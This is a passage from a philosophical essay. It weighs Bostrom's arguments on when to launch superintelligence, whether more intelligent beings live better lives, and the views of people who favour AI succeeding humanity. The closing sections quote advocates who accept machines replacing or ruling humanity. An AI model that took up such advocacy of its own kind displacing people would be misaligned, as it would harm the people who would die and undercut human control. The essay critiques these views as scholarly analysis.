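Some people would lose more than others from a permanent stop. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. Under the simple model, someone with 60 years left should accept a risk of up to 25 per cent, while someone with 8 years left should accept up to 71 per cent. The old and the sick are also less able to wait for a safer launch. Poor people tend to have fewer years left than rich people, even though poor countries have younger populations, and they may have more to gain from greater wealth.

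Bostrom concludes that anyone who gives extra weight to the worse off should usually favour an earlier launch. One opposing view is that about seventy years make a full life and further years add little. On this view, the old would gain much less from superintelligence, and an early launch would put the young at risk of losing most of what matters. Bostrom thinks the view is attractive only because old age now tends to bring illness and loneliness. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Their reluctance shows that old people value more time even in poor health, but not that they would accept a large risk to everyone else to get it.

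### What the life-expectancy models leave out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of using his new paper's restriction to existing people as "a kind of deniability clause". Much of Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Häggström worries that policymakers will take the new paper as advice to hurry, while Bostrom can answer critics by saying he was only exploring one perspective.

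Bostrom gave an answer of this kind on LessWrong. He said he would not argue that the perspective is correct, but that it might be one component of a more plausible view. When ethics is complicated, he said, it is useful to study the components separately. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy. But if future generations are another component, we cannot decide when to launch just by finding the best date for existing people, and the surgery analogy makes this easy to forget.

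Häggström also doubts that the models describe what existing people want. He thinks most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, but his point does not depend on the exact figure. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* noted that people want their children to be happy, the world to continue and their surroundings to make sense to them. Bostrom replied that people also love their parents, so concern for family is a reason both for and against delay, and that AI might make the world easier to understand. He accepted that the wish for the world to continue would need a separate analysis. Many living people have this wish, so leaving it out is a large omission even in a study limited to the living.

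A heart patient also consents to the risk of her own operation, whereas the developers of superintelligence would impose a risk on everyone. Häggström thinks unanimous consent is too much to ask, but wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. Bostrom replied on LessWrong that it helps to know the consequences of each option, no matter who decides. His reply defends the calculation but doesn't settle who has the right to act on it. A permanent stop also raises a question of consent, since some dying people would want the chance of a cure. The cases differ somewhat, because a stop leaves those people with an illness they already have, while a launch exposes others to a new danger.

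Another objection on LessWrong starts from Bostrom's footnote that the risk could instead represent the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. On that reading, a launch might be certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each. The three would have 4,200 years between them, slightly more than the 4,000 that all 100 have now, so average life expectancy would rise. Almost everyone would find this monstrous, yet it leaves survivors who could have descendants, while a 97 per cent chance of extinction probably leaves nobody. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only what happens to life expectancy and was never meant to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He added that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same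 chance. These replies are fair, but they also confirm that a gain in life expectancy is far from enough to justify a launch.

The models also include no outcome worse than death. Several commenters feared that a few people would control superintelligence and keep everyone else in servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life after success would be good, the highest acceptable risk of failure in the simple model would fall from 97 to 49 per cent.

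Finally, some objected that superintelligence is not the only hope for longer life, citing research on ageing, more intelligent human scientists, and cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in case later medicine can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would make longer delays better for the living, though he thought progress on ageing had been slow and few people were choosing cryonics. In an example from his paper, if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would involve about as much risk of death as waiting less than 10 years does now.

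The living would lose less from a permanent stop if treatments for ageing arrived without superintelligence. They would lose most if human-level researchers could not develop these treatments in time, however many worked on the problem.

### Greater wealth instead of longer life

Advocates also expect greater intelligence to make people richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) imagines a planner who must decide how long to run AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of human extinction every year. As Bostrom summarises the results, how long the planner should run the AI depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. The planner will tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces mortality.

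A simplified calculation, with a one-off risk instead of a yearly one, shows why. Suppose a year of life at present living standards is worth 5 units, and that doubling someone's consumption would add 1 unit if each extra pound were worth as much to her as the one before. In practice, an extra pound is worth less to her the richer she is. If its value halves each time her consumption doubles, a fiftyfold rise in consumption adds 3.9 units, and she should accept a risk of death of up to 44 per cent to get it. If its value falls to a quarter with each doubling, the same rise adds just under 1 unit, and she should accept a risk of at most about 16 per cent. In that case, even unlimited wealth would not justify a risk above 17 per cent.

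Longer life does not lose its value in this way. Doubling the years a person has left, at the same standard of living, doubles their total value whether or not she cares about getting richer. She would therefore accept a risk of death of up to 50 per cent in exchange, unless she values later years less. This is why Jones's planner accepts so much more risk when AI can reduce mortality, and why Bostrom's simple model, which is about mortality, gives such high limits for acceptable risk.

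Jones's planner may also choose to stop for good. Each year of growth makes people richer, so the next year of growth is less valuable, while the yearly risk stays the same. Eventually another year may not be worth the risk. If the planner stopped then, the living would lose very little, at least in consumption.

Wealth is also among the benefits least likely to require minds above the human level. Energy, land or materials might limit what a million copies of a competent engineer could produce before their intelligence did.

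### How a little concern for the future changes the answer

One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the delay model on the assumption that people would give up 10 per cent of their own life expectancy for all future generations. If the risk that a launch causes extinction starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, purely self-interested people should wait 8 months and can then expect to live about 1,120 years. People willing to give up the 10 per cent would wait 11 years and expect to live about 1,008 years. The longer wait would cut the risk of extinction at launch from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent.

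None of the starting points the commenter tried still called for an immediate launch, and every delay grew by at least four years. If people were willing to give up half their life expectancy, the delays were at least 28 years. The sacrifice would achieve nothing in cases where safety never improves, but where it does improve, even mild concern for posterity removes much of the case for haste.

### Astronomical waste

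Bostrom's best-known argument about future generations, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), starts from the number of people the universe could support. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. If a life lasts about a century, each second of delay in settling the supercluster prevents roughly 10¹⁴ lives. He also considered minds running on computers powered by the stars, and estimated that each century of delay would then prevent about 10³⁸ lives.

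Bostrom concluded from these figures that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, and a civilisation that could flourish for a billion years would lose only 1 per cent of that time if it were delayed by ten million years. Reducing existential risk raises the chance of having any of that time. Someone who adds up the wellbeing of everyone who might live should therefore accept a delay of about ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

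The argument strongly supports delay if the delay makes the future safer and eventually ends. The same argument seems to weigh strongly against a permanent stop, because a stop might give up everything beyond Earth.

But both versions of the calculation count human lives. The first needs only biological people living near other stars, and the second needs roughly human minds running on computers. Both require the technology to reach other stars and live there, but not minds more intelligent than people's are now. Greater intelligence might only bring that technology sooner. Suppose human-level minds would take 10,000 years to develop it and superintelligence would take 100. The 9,900-year delay is about 0.001 per cent of a billion-year future. By Bostrom's reasoning, even a very small reduction in existential risk would be worth more than avoiding that delay.

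A permanent stop would waste an astronomical amount only if human-level minds could never settle other stars, or if lives above the human level would be much better than human lives. Nobody has shown that interstellar settlement requires superhuman intelligence. Human-level machines may be well suited to it, since a copied mind needs no food and could switch itself off for a journey of several thousand years.

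### The danger of remaining on Earth as we are

The more serious harm to future generations may be a higher risk of extinction. Suppose that pandemics, wars and other dangers give humanity a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year. If that never changes, humanity can expect to last another 1,000 years. If superintelligence cut the yearly chance to one in a million, humanity could expect to last a million years. Someone who values the future in proportion to its length would then accept a launch with up to a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction, if the only alternative were a 0.1 per cent risk every year for ever. This calculation applies Bostrom's simple model to a civilisation instead of a patient.

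When delay is possible, however, future generations have much more reason to be patient than the living do. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk of launching superintelligence with the background risk that builds up while humanity waits. Binder was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and he warned that people who care about their own survival should be willing to take larger risks.

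The difference arises because a person risks far more by waiting than a civilisation does. The average person in Bostrom's model has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, so when safety improves by 10 per cent a year, she does best to launch once the risk is down to about 19 per cent. By the same reasoning, humanity as a whole does best to wait until the risk is about 1 per cent if its chance of extinction is 0.1 per cent each year. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best delay is 8 months for her and about 29 years for humanity.

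We also do not know whether protecting humanity requires minds above the human level. Large numbers of human-level machines could search for dangerous pathogens, develop vaccines and check that countries keep to their treaties. Distant space settlements would protect humanity from many disasters on Earth. But a stop might leave the world with human-level machines that help people build new weapons, and defenders might need greater intelligence to keep up. The case for a permanent stop is much weaker if the background risk would stay high without superintelligence, because even a small yearly risk of extinction, if it persists, makes extinction almost certain eventually.

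### Who would count a smaller future as a loss

All of these calculations assume that it is bad if people who could have lived never do. In *Human Extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2023) distinguishes several views about this. On equivalence views, how bad human extinction is depends entirely on how it happens. An asteroid that killed everyone would be terrible because of the suffering and early deaths, but nothing bad would have happened if everyone freely decided to have no children and lived out a happy life. On further-loss views, extinction also involves losses beyond any harm to the people who die, such as the happy lives that would have followed. On pro-extinction views, it would be better in some way if humanity no longer existed.

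Suppose a permanent stop leaves humanity on Earth, and an asteroid kills all eight billion people in the year 3000. With superintelligence, people would have deflected it, and a trillion more people would have lived after them. Supporters of equivalence views and further-loss views can both count the eight billion deaths against the stop, but only those who hold a further-loss view can add the trillion lives. If the stop only keeps humanity from spreading to other stars, and nobody dies early because of it, someone with an equivalence view has no reason to think anything has gone wrong.

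Not every further-loss view gives grounds to oppose a permanent stop either. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible will object to a stop if it reduces the total. But another person may regret extinction mainly because it would end science, art and other projects that generations have worked on. A human-level civilisation that lasted a million years could continue all of these. This person would count the stop as a loss only if it cut that history short, or if some of the best possible achievements of those projects, such as a full understanding of the deepest mathematics, were beyond any human-level mind.

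## Whether a more intelligent being would live a better life

The example of humans living at 70 and posthumans at 100 assumed that greater intelligence makes life better for whoever has it. John Stuart Mill defended a related claim in *Utilitarianism* (1861), arguing that people who know both simple and intellectual pleasures prefer the intellectual ones.

### Mill's competent judges

Mill thought that only pleasure and freedom from pain are worth wanting for their own sake, but that some pleasures are of a higher kind than others. To rank two pleasures, he proposed asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, and not because they feel they ought to, that pleasure is more desirable. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other, it is higher in quality. Mill was confident that few people would agree to become an animal in return for all the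 pleasures an animal can have, and that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if she were sure that fools are more content. He concluded that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". If the fool disagrees, Mill argued, it is because he knows only his own side of the question.

An advocate of growth can extend Mill's test to posthumans. A posthuman who used to be human would know both kinds of life, and if she refused to go back, that would count in favour of hers. But no such posthuman exists yet, and it is doubtful that even Socrates can judge between his own life and a fool's, since he has never been a fool and may be unable to enjoy a simple amusement as a fool does.

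People also tend to approve of whatever life they end up with. Bostrom (2008) notes in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* that many able-bodied people think they would rather die than live with paraplegia, while most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. He takes this as a reason to trust those with experience. It is also a reason to be cautious about Mill's test. If people can come to value their lives after losing an ability, a posthuman might value hers even if the change had not improved it.

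### Perfectionism

In *Perfectionism* (1993), the philosopher Thomas Hurka argues, without appealing to judges, that a good human life develops to a high degree the properties that make us human. These include our physical nature, the theoretical rationality we use to form beliefs, and the practical rationality we use to pursue goals. Hurka gives more weight to knowledge that is general and explains many other things, and to goals that organise many smaller ones. In his view, then, understanding a law of physics is worth more than knowing how many bricks are in a wall.

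On this view, intelligence is almost part of the good itself. A mind that could hold all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof at once and see why the theorem is true would have a kind of knowledge that Hurka values highly and no human has.

However, Hurka bases his theory on human nature, and posthumans might have a different nature. In response to such views, Bostrom argues that a posthuman could develop her reason at least as well as a human can. He adds that if developing our reason is what is good for us, then it would be good for us to become posthumans who can reason better.

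Conclusions about well-being are harder to draw from perfectionism. Hurka presents perfection as good, rather than as good *for* the person who has it, and he does not count pleasure as part of it. A brilliant and miserable mathematician could do very well by his standard. A perfectionist might therefore think that greater minds would make the universe better without thinking that they would have happier lives, or lives that anyone would want.

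### Bostrom's case for posthuman lives

Bostrom defines a posthuman as someone with at least one "general central capacity" far beyond the present human maximum. He lists three of these capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy and active. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and the ability to appreciate things like music, humour and mathematics. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and respond fittingly to events and other people.

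On this definition, a person of ordinary intelligence who stayed healthy for 500 years would be posthuman. Bostrom could therefore be right that posthuman lives would be good even if extra intelligence did nothing to improve them.

In "Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up", Nick Bostrom argues that some possible posthuman ways of living would be very good, and that most people now alive could benefit greatly from becoming posthuman in one of those ways. He sets aside whether this is feasible, what it would cost and how it would affect society, and he assumes that posthumans and humans would have the same moral status. He accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched, as some human lives are.

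In Bostrom's illustration, the early changes are modest. You concentrate better, remember names when you need them and hear structure you used to miss in music. By your 170th birthday you have invented new art forms, and you listen to music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak.

Bostrom's argument about cognition starts from what people already want. They drink coffee to stay alert, regret losing sleep and pay for education, on which US governments spent 5.7 per cent of national income in 2003. To argue that people have reason to want more than a slight improvement, Bostrom uses something like Mill's test. In his experience, gifted people are at least as eager to improve their abilities as everyone else. He suspects that money and fame explain only part of this. He predicts that if people were kept in solitary confinement for life with books, paints and musical instruments, the most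 talented would work at least as hard as the others to develop their talents. Becoming better still does not seem to be worth less to a fine musician, in the way that an extra $100 is worth much less to a millionaire than to a poor person. Bostrom thinks it implausible that further gains would lose their value just beyond the present human range.

His evidence here is thin, consisting of personal observation and a prediction about an imaginary prison. He admits that some people may have developed their gift because they already cared about it, which would make their eagerness a poor guide to its value. The value of further gains could also decline gradually instead of stopping at the human limit.

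Bostrom also argues, without relying on judges, that posthumans could have more kinds of thoughts and experiences than humans can, and that it would be surprising if the small range open to us already contained the best. He compares us to a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. When a sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and the sea, the tribe can reasonably expect to find something of great value there before anyone explores it. This is a good reason to think the best posthuman life would be better than the best human one. But the worst posthuman life might also be worse than any human life, and the argument does not show which kind a particular posthuman would have.

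### Whether the person would survive the change

Even if posthuman lives would be very good, it might not be good for a human to become posthuman. In Bostrom's example, an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs may agree that the composer Joseph Haydn's life is better than his own, but he could not become Haydn without losing his memories, goals, skills and personality. If those make him who he is, Bloggs would no longer exist, so he could not benefit.

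Bostrom thinks a person could become posthuman without losing any of these. The case for survival is strongest if she gains new abilities, can still use her old ones, and changes gradually through steps she freely chooses. It also helps if she keeps her memories and many of her desires and relationships, and if the change fits the story of her life as she understands it. He does not think every condition has to hold, since we don't demand as much of emigration or religious conversion.

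He also points out that an infant changes enormously in becoming an adult. If our idea of identity is loose enough that the infant survives this, a human should also be able to survive becoming posthuman. If our idea is stricter, so that neither survives, it is unclear why survival in that sense matters, because nobody thinks growing up is a misfortune. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a great change must amount to death, but an adult has many more friendships, projects and convictions to lose than an infant does.

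The philosopher Walter Glannon objects to lives of 200 years or more on similar grounds, because he thinks memories and plans could not connect a person to her later self over that long. Bostrom replies that people can form plans that take centuries, and that better memory would strengthen the connection. He adds that Glannon's reasoning would also imply that it is undesirable for a small child to grow up.

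How a person becomes more intelligent matters too. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, in *Humanity's End* (2010), warns that the most dramatic ways of increasing our cognitive powers could kill us. For example, if someone's brain is scanned and a copy is run on a computer, the original person might die and the copy might be a new person. An artificial mind that was never human does not face this problem. If it has any well-being at all, an advocate of creating it has to show only that its life would be good.

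### Pleasure

Bostrom means his view to fit many theories of what makes a life go well, but how much intelligence matters depends on which theory is right. Hedonists believe that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. If they are right, intelligence is valuable only as a means to more pleasure or less pain. It can help a person find new pleasures and avoid disasters, but it can also make her worry about disasters that never happen.

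Someone who wanted to create the happiest possible being might do better to improve its mood directly than to make it more intelligent. Bostrom suggests that a differently built mind could feel more bliss than any human while still responding sensibly to its surroundings. Varying degrees of pleasure could guide it, as pleasure and pain guide us. Such a mind would need a particular emotional design, but not obviously more intelligence than people already have.

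A well-known example in Roger Crisp's *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997) makes many people doubt this kind of hedonism. A soul waiting to be born can choose the life of Haydn or the life of an oyster. Haydn writes wonderful music, enjoys success and popularity, and dies at 77. The oyster feels only mild pleasure, like that of a person floating very drunk in a warm bath, but its life can be as long as the soul likes.

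If Haydn had 100 units of pleasure a year for 77 years, he had 7,700 in total. An oyster with a hundredth of a unit a year would overtake him after 770,000 years. Someone who only adds up pleasure has to choose the oyster's life if it is long enough, but most people would still choose Haydn's. Mill could explain their choice by saying that no amount of the oyster's pleasure equals the higher pleasures of composing.

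The example of Haydn and the oyster gives little support to the idea that a posthuman life would be better than any human life, however long. An advocate of growth might reach that conclusion by expecting posthuman pleasures to be as far above Haydn's as his are above the oyster's. But the oyster also has no friends, memories or projects, and the soul that prefers Haydn's life may be choosing these rather than his intelligence. If the alternative to Haydn were a cheerful gardener of ordinary intelligence who lived for a thousand years with people she loved, many would choose the gardener's life. Intelligence may matter a great deal up to the point where it makes a rich life possible, and much less after that.

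### Satisfied desires

On another theory, a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. Here too intelligence is mainly a means, unless she wants to be intelligent or to understand things for their own sake. It can also give her new desires, some very hard to satisfy. Suppose a human has 10 equally strong desires and satisfies 9, while a posthuman has 1,000 and satisfies 600. The posthuman is far better off if we count satisfied desires, even after subtracting her 400 unsatisfied ones. But she is worse off if we compare proportions, since she satisfies 60 per cent of her desires and the human satisfies 90 per cent.

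Someone may also want something that is incompatible with becoming posthuman. Bostrom imagines that Mr Bloggs is deeply committed to his wife, who very much wants him to remain human. He might then be worse off overall as a posthuman, even if he understood more and stayed healthy longer. Bostrom considers this a special case and thinks posthumans could keep most of the commitments people have, often more reliably than humans can.

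A more refined version of the theory bases value on what people would want if they were better informed. The philosopher David Lewis proposed such an account. In Bostrom's wording, something is valuable for a person if and only if she would value it when perfectly rational, well informed and acquainted with it. On this account, a posthuman way of life could be valuable for someone who doesn't want it now. But Bostrom accepts that better-informed people might stop wanting enhancement, so the theory alone doesn't favour it.

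### Objective goods

Other philosophers believe that some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Their lists usually include knowledge, achievement and friendship, and often pleasure and the appreciation of beauty. The case for counting intelligence as part of a good life is strongest under these objective theories, because deep understanding is hard to separate from the ability to understand. Intelligence is less closely connected with friendship, since close friends need not be clever.

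Knowledge and achievement require a person to use her abilities. Vaccari, in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019), imagines that his parents gave him the capacity to be a mathematical genius but that he would rather drink beer and watch soap operas. He might be happy, but not because of his unused talent. He also borrows an example from Buchanan and colleagues, in which Cynthia has the empathy and emotional intelligence that could have made her a kind social worker, but uses them to cheat retired people out of their money. Bostrom says he calls a capacity valuable only in the sense that money or health is valuable, because it normally makes a life better. Vaccari replies that "normally" is hard to define for beings and societies that do not exist.

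Whether a posthuman would achieve more than we do depends on how we measure achievement. If solving a problem counts for more the harder it is for the solver, she gains nothing from finding our hardest problems easy, and she may achieve no more in a lifetime than we do. She could achieve far more if what counts is the importance of the result or the depth of her understanding. Bostrom thinks she could take on harder challenges, and that growing minds discover new kinds of worthwhile projects. He also doubts that she would lose her taste for simpler things, because someone who learns to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs.

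### Agar on losing what we value

Agar accepts some enhancement but objects to radical enhancement, which *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010) defines as raising human abilities far beyond what is currently possible for us. He believes it would cut people off from much of what they value, even if they felt no loss afterwards.

Part of his argument concerns why people value their abilities. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) explains it with the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's example of chess. A good player may win prize money, which is an external good because playing well only causes it. Planning a strategy and thinking through an endgame are internal goods because they are part of playing. Someone who could see the best move in every position at once would win every prize but have no planning left to do. If she wanted only the prizes, a chess computer could choose her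 moves without any change to her brain.

Agar makes a similar point about sport in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). He thinks we care about a great marathon partly because we can imagine running it. If a runner with artificial legs finished in ten minutes, her run would mean less to us.

Bostrom's reply about harder challenges applies here too, since posthumans could invent games that absorb them as chess absorbs us. Agar can accept this because he is a species relativist, someone who thinks members of one species may properly value experiences that have no value for members of another. Posthuman games might be wonderful for posthumans without giving humans any reason to give up chess. Agar's objection therefore applies to changing humans but has much less force against creating new minds, which would have no human attachments to lose.

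Agar also worries that people with very long lives might become more afraid of death and less attached to the people and causes they now love. Greater intelligence could weaken attachments too. In Bostrom's own story of improvement, you stop spending weekends in the pub talking about football with your old friends and find new friends with more important things to discuss. Bostrom says your life has improved by any reasonable standard, but your old friends might disagree, and you might have disagreed before the change.

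A person who became more intelligent would probably judge her new life to be better, but Agar doesn't think this settles whether it is. His example is the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which emotionless alien duplicates replace people and see nothing to regret. The humans are still right to resist. If a change alters the standards by which a person judges her life, her later approval may be a result of the change and not evidence that it was good. This is a serious problem for extending Mill's test, because everyone who could compare the two lives would already have changed.

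In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) doubts that humans share as many values as Agar's argument needs. People everywhere care about survival, security and their children, but they disagree about much else. They may also share a dislike of human limits, and someone can have human values without wanting to remain human. Blackford takes the problem of changing standards more seriously. He thinks we can choose only by the values we have now, but those values include some openness to change, as when people take up new ways of life. He favours small steps because radical enhancement would be so unusual.

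*Weak transhumanism* (Brennan, 2023) presents moderate enhancement as a non-radical path to radical enhancement. If each generation raised its abilities by a tenth, they would more than double in eight generations. No generation would suddenly lose touch with its parents' values, and each could stop if it disliked the results. However, the eighth generation might have lost something that the first would never have agreed to give up.

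### Vaccari on unintelligible goods

Vaccari argues that we cannot have good reason to become posthuman if we cannot understand what posthuman life would be like. Someone who has never tried kite-surfing can still have reasons to try it, because she knows that she likes flying and taking risks. To compare posthuman lives with ours in the same way, we would have to think of posthumans as beings like us who share enough of our values. But advocates also expect posthumans to have thoughts and feelings that no human can have. One advocate, Bostrom, wrote in *Transhumanist Values* that we may be no better able to realistically imagine a posthuman's life than chimpanzees are to imagine ours. Vaccari concludes that the benefit of becoming posthuman is unknown and therefore cannot give us a reason to do it.

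Bostrom's use of Lewis's account seems to show how posthuman goods could already be among our values. Someone who loves music but has never heard Bach's Mass in B Minor may already value it in this sense, because he would enjoy it if he knew it. Vaccari repeats a reply from Agar, who compares Bostrom to "a home buyer prepared to purchase sight unseen". Agar imagines posthumans with a highly developed sense of smell who enjoy the scent of dog excrement. We would have no reason to count this among our values now, or to alter our children so that they could enjoy it too.

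Bostrom thinks we can see at least "the nearer shores" of posthuman life, such as better memory, fewer mistakes and a deeper understanding of music, because these extend things we already enjoy. For stranger goods, he compares us to children who cannot understand why adults make so much fuss about romantic love. Children, however, have good evidence that romantic love is worth having, because adults who were once children can tell them so, while nobody can yet tell us the same about posthuman life.

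Vaccari has a stronger objection to making posthumanity a goal for the whole species. People with different values would choose different enhancements, and nobody could predict the overall result. But Bostrom claims only that some posthuman lives would be very good and that most people could benefit from living one. He can defend that claim by describing the parts of such lives that we understand, without predicting how most posthumans would live.

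Even a complete unknown can be worth exploring if explorers can come back. The tribe in the valley could send a few volunteers over the ridge and listen to what they report. If Agar's objection is right, though, the volunteers might return with such different standards that the tribe could not tell whether to trust them. Vaccari applies his argument equally to opponents of enhancement who predict an appalling posthuman future, since they know no more about that future than advocates of enhancement do. His argument therefore does not favour staying as we are.

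### Whether intelligent people are happier

In *Does Intelligence Boost Happiness?* (2012), Ruut Veenhoven and Yowon Choi reviewed 23 studies that compared individuals' IQ scores with how happy they said they were, and found no correlation overall. But across 143 countries, they found a strong positive correlation between average IQ and average happiness. They suggested that people gain more from living in an intelligent society than from being more intelligent than their neighbours.

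Comparing countries' average IQ scores and happiness cannot establish that intelligence makes people happier. Countries with higher average scores also tend to be richer and healthier, with better schools, and these could raise both test scores and happiness. Many national IQ figures also come from small or unrepresentative samples.

Afia Ali and colleagues (2013) found a link between intelligence and happiness in a survey of 6,870 adults in England. Those with verbal IQs of 70 to 99, as estimated by a reading test, reported being less happy than those with IQs of 120 to 129. Income, health, neurotic symptoms and the need for help with daily tasks together accounted for about half of the association. This suggests that intelligence may contribute to happiness partly by helping people earn more and stay well, though a survey taken at one time cannot establish causation. A society could also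 give people some of these advantages without making anyone more intelligent.

These studies are most relevant to modest enhancement. Bostrom estimates that choosing the best of a thousand embryos might raise a child's IQ from 100 to 124, which is well within the range that Ali's team studied. On this evidence, such a child would probably not be much happier.

The studies are a much weaker guide to minds far beyond the human range. An IQ score compares a person with others of the same age rather than measuring an absolute amount of intelligence, so we can't predict a superintelligence's happiness by extending the trend between scores of 100 and 130. The people in the studies also live in a world made for people of roughly average ability. A very clever child may be lonely because few others share her interests, whereas Bostrom assumes that posthumans would live among other posthumans, in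 a society suited to them.

Self-reported happiness is also only part of what makes a life good on most theories. Someone who says she is fairly happy may be comparing her life with the lives of people around her, and her answer gives little idea of how much she understands or has achieved. A hedonist has more reason to care about the findings, but they come from humans, who have broadly similar emotions even when they differ in intelligence. Designers of an artificial mind could give it human intelligence and constant joy, or enormous intelligence and no capacity for pleasure, and no survey of humans can show how such a mind would experience its life.

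## The view that more intelligent machines should succeed humanity

If artificial minds could have much better lives than people do, it may seem natural to want more of them. Some people go further and support succession, in which such minds replace humanity. Their reasons include spreading consciousness through the universe and the moral failings of humans as evolved apes. Several of their reasons have little to do with intelligence.

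### From mind children to worthy successors

Hans Moravec presented intelligent machines as humanity's offspring in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, six years before Minsky did the same. The comparison makes succession sound ordinary, because parents expect to die before their children and usually hope the children will do better. Some of the successors Minsky imagined would be former humans with replacement brains, but machines built from scratch would be our children only in the sense that we made them.

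Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest award, makes the same comparison. He sees no reason why AI that becomes smarter than people shouldn't also become more powerful if it can. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he criticised the assumption that people should control AI, saying that no parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

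But parents do restrain their children, and societies lock up adults who kill. Being someone's heir doesn't give anyone the right to kill them. Sutton may be right about DNA, but most people who object to the killing of humanity are worried about the people who would die.

Others appeal to evolution. At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a similar belief within effective accelerationism, a movement the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022. Verdon believes the universe tends towards ever more intelligent systems and that people should advance this process by developing AI as fast as possible.

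But evolution favours whatever survives and reproduces, which need not be good. Replacing "good" with something measurable, such as complexity, doesn't help much. One standard measure of complexity is the length of a thing's shortest full description. By that measure, a page of random letters is more complex than a page of Shakespeare.

Musk, who disagreed with Page in 2015, now sounds closer to him. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had used the same image in 2017 for one of two possible futures, the other being that people merge with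 the machines. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes Altman's later statement that OpenAI wants to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them".

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur and AI market researcher, has done the most to turn succession into a goal developers could aim at. He thinks advanced AI should lead to a "worthy successor", a mind powerful and wise enough that people would gladly let it, instead of humanity, "determine the future path of life itself" (quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society). On his podcast, The Trajectory, he interviews researchers about which posthuman intelligences deserve to steer the future. He also speaks of "potentia", which Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, tentatively interprets as the spark of life.

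In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's reporter met people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape US AI policy. When former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

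Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. If AI could carry the flame further, and have kinds of bliss and moral value that people can't imagine, he thought we should consider letting it. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist hoped humans would merge with AI, though he expected only a select group to make it through. A researcher at a major AI company didn't mind if no humans survived. He said AIs learn from human writing, so the human spirit would live on in some sense.

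Faggella's standard rules out a successor that is merely powerful, and his image of the flame implies that it must also be conscious. But because one torch can light another without going out, the image supports creating conscious machines and gives no reason to end humanity. It is also unclear whose preference makes a successor worthy. Faggella may find one fairly soon if only the people in the room must prefer it, but finding one could take a very long time if nearly everyone alive must agree.

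The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted by Futurism, thinks that few people believe humans should make way for AI, but that those who do hold very influential positions. Many more may accept rule by AI without wanting it. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports that an employee of a large AI lab did not prefer this outcome, but saw no other option after superintelligence and thought it much better than everyone dying. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds every alternative to a handover that he knows of worse or unstable, except not building superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, rejects a "handover" of society to AI. People who expect a handover can still hope that the machines will look after humanity for ever, so their reluctant acceptance should not count as support for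 succession.

### Shiller's argument for artificial replacement

The most careful argument for succession is the philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). Shiller assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, so that they can be conscious, fall in love and wonder about the structure of reality. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects. Evolution shaped our bodies and minds for survival rather than well-being, so we age, want things we can't have and treat each other cruelly. Shiller sees no need to pass any of this on.

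He adds a moral claim, the Future Beneficence Principle: we should make a comparatively small sacrifice if it would make the lives of future generations much better, even if it changes who those generations are. The last clause matters because the artificial beings would exist instead of future humans, so replacing humans would not improve anyone's life in the ordinary sense.

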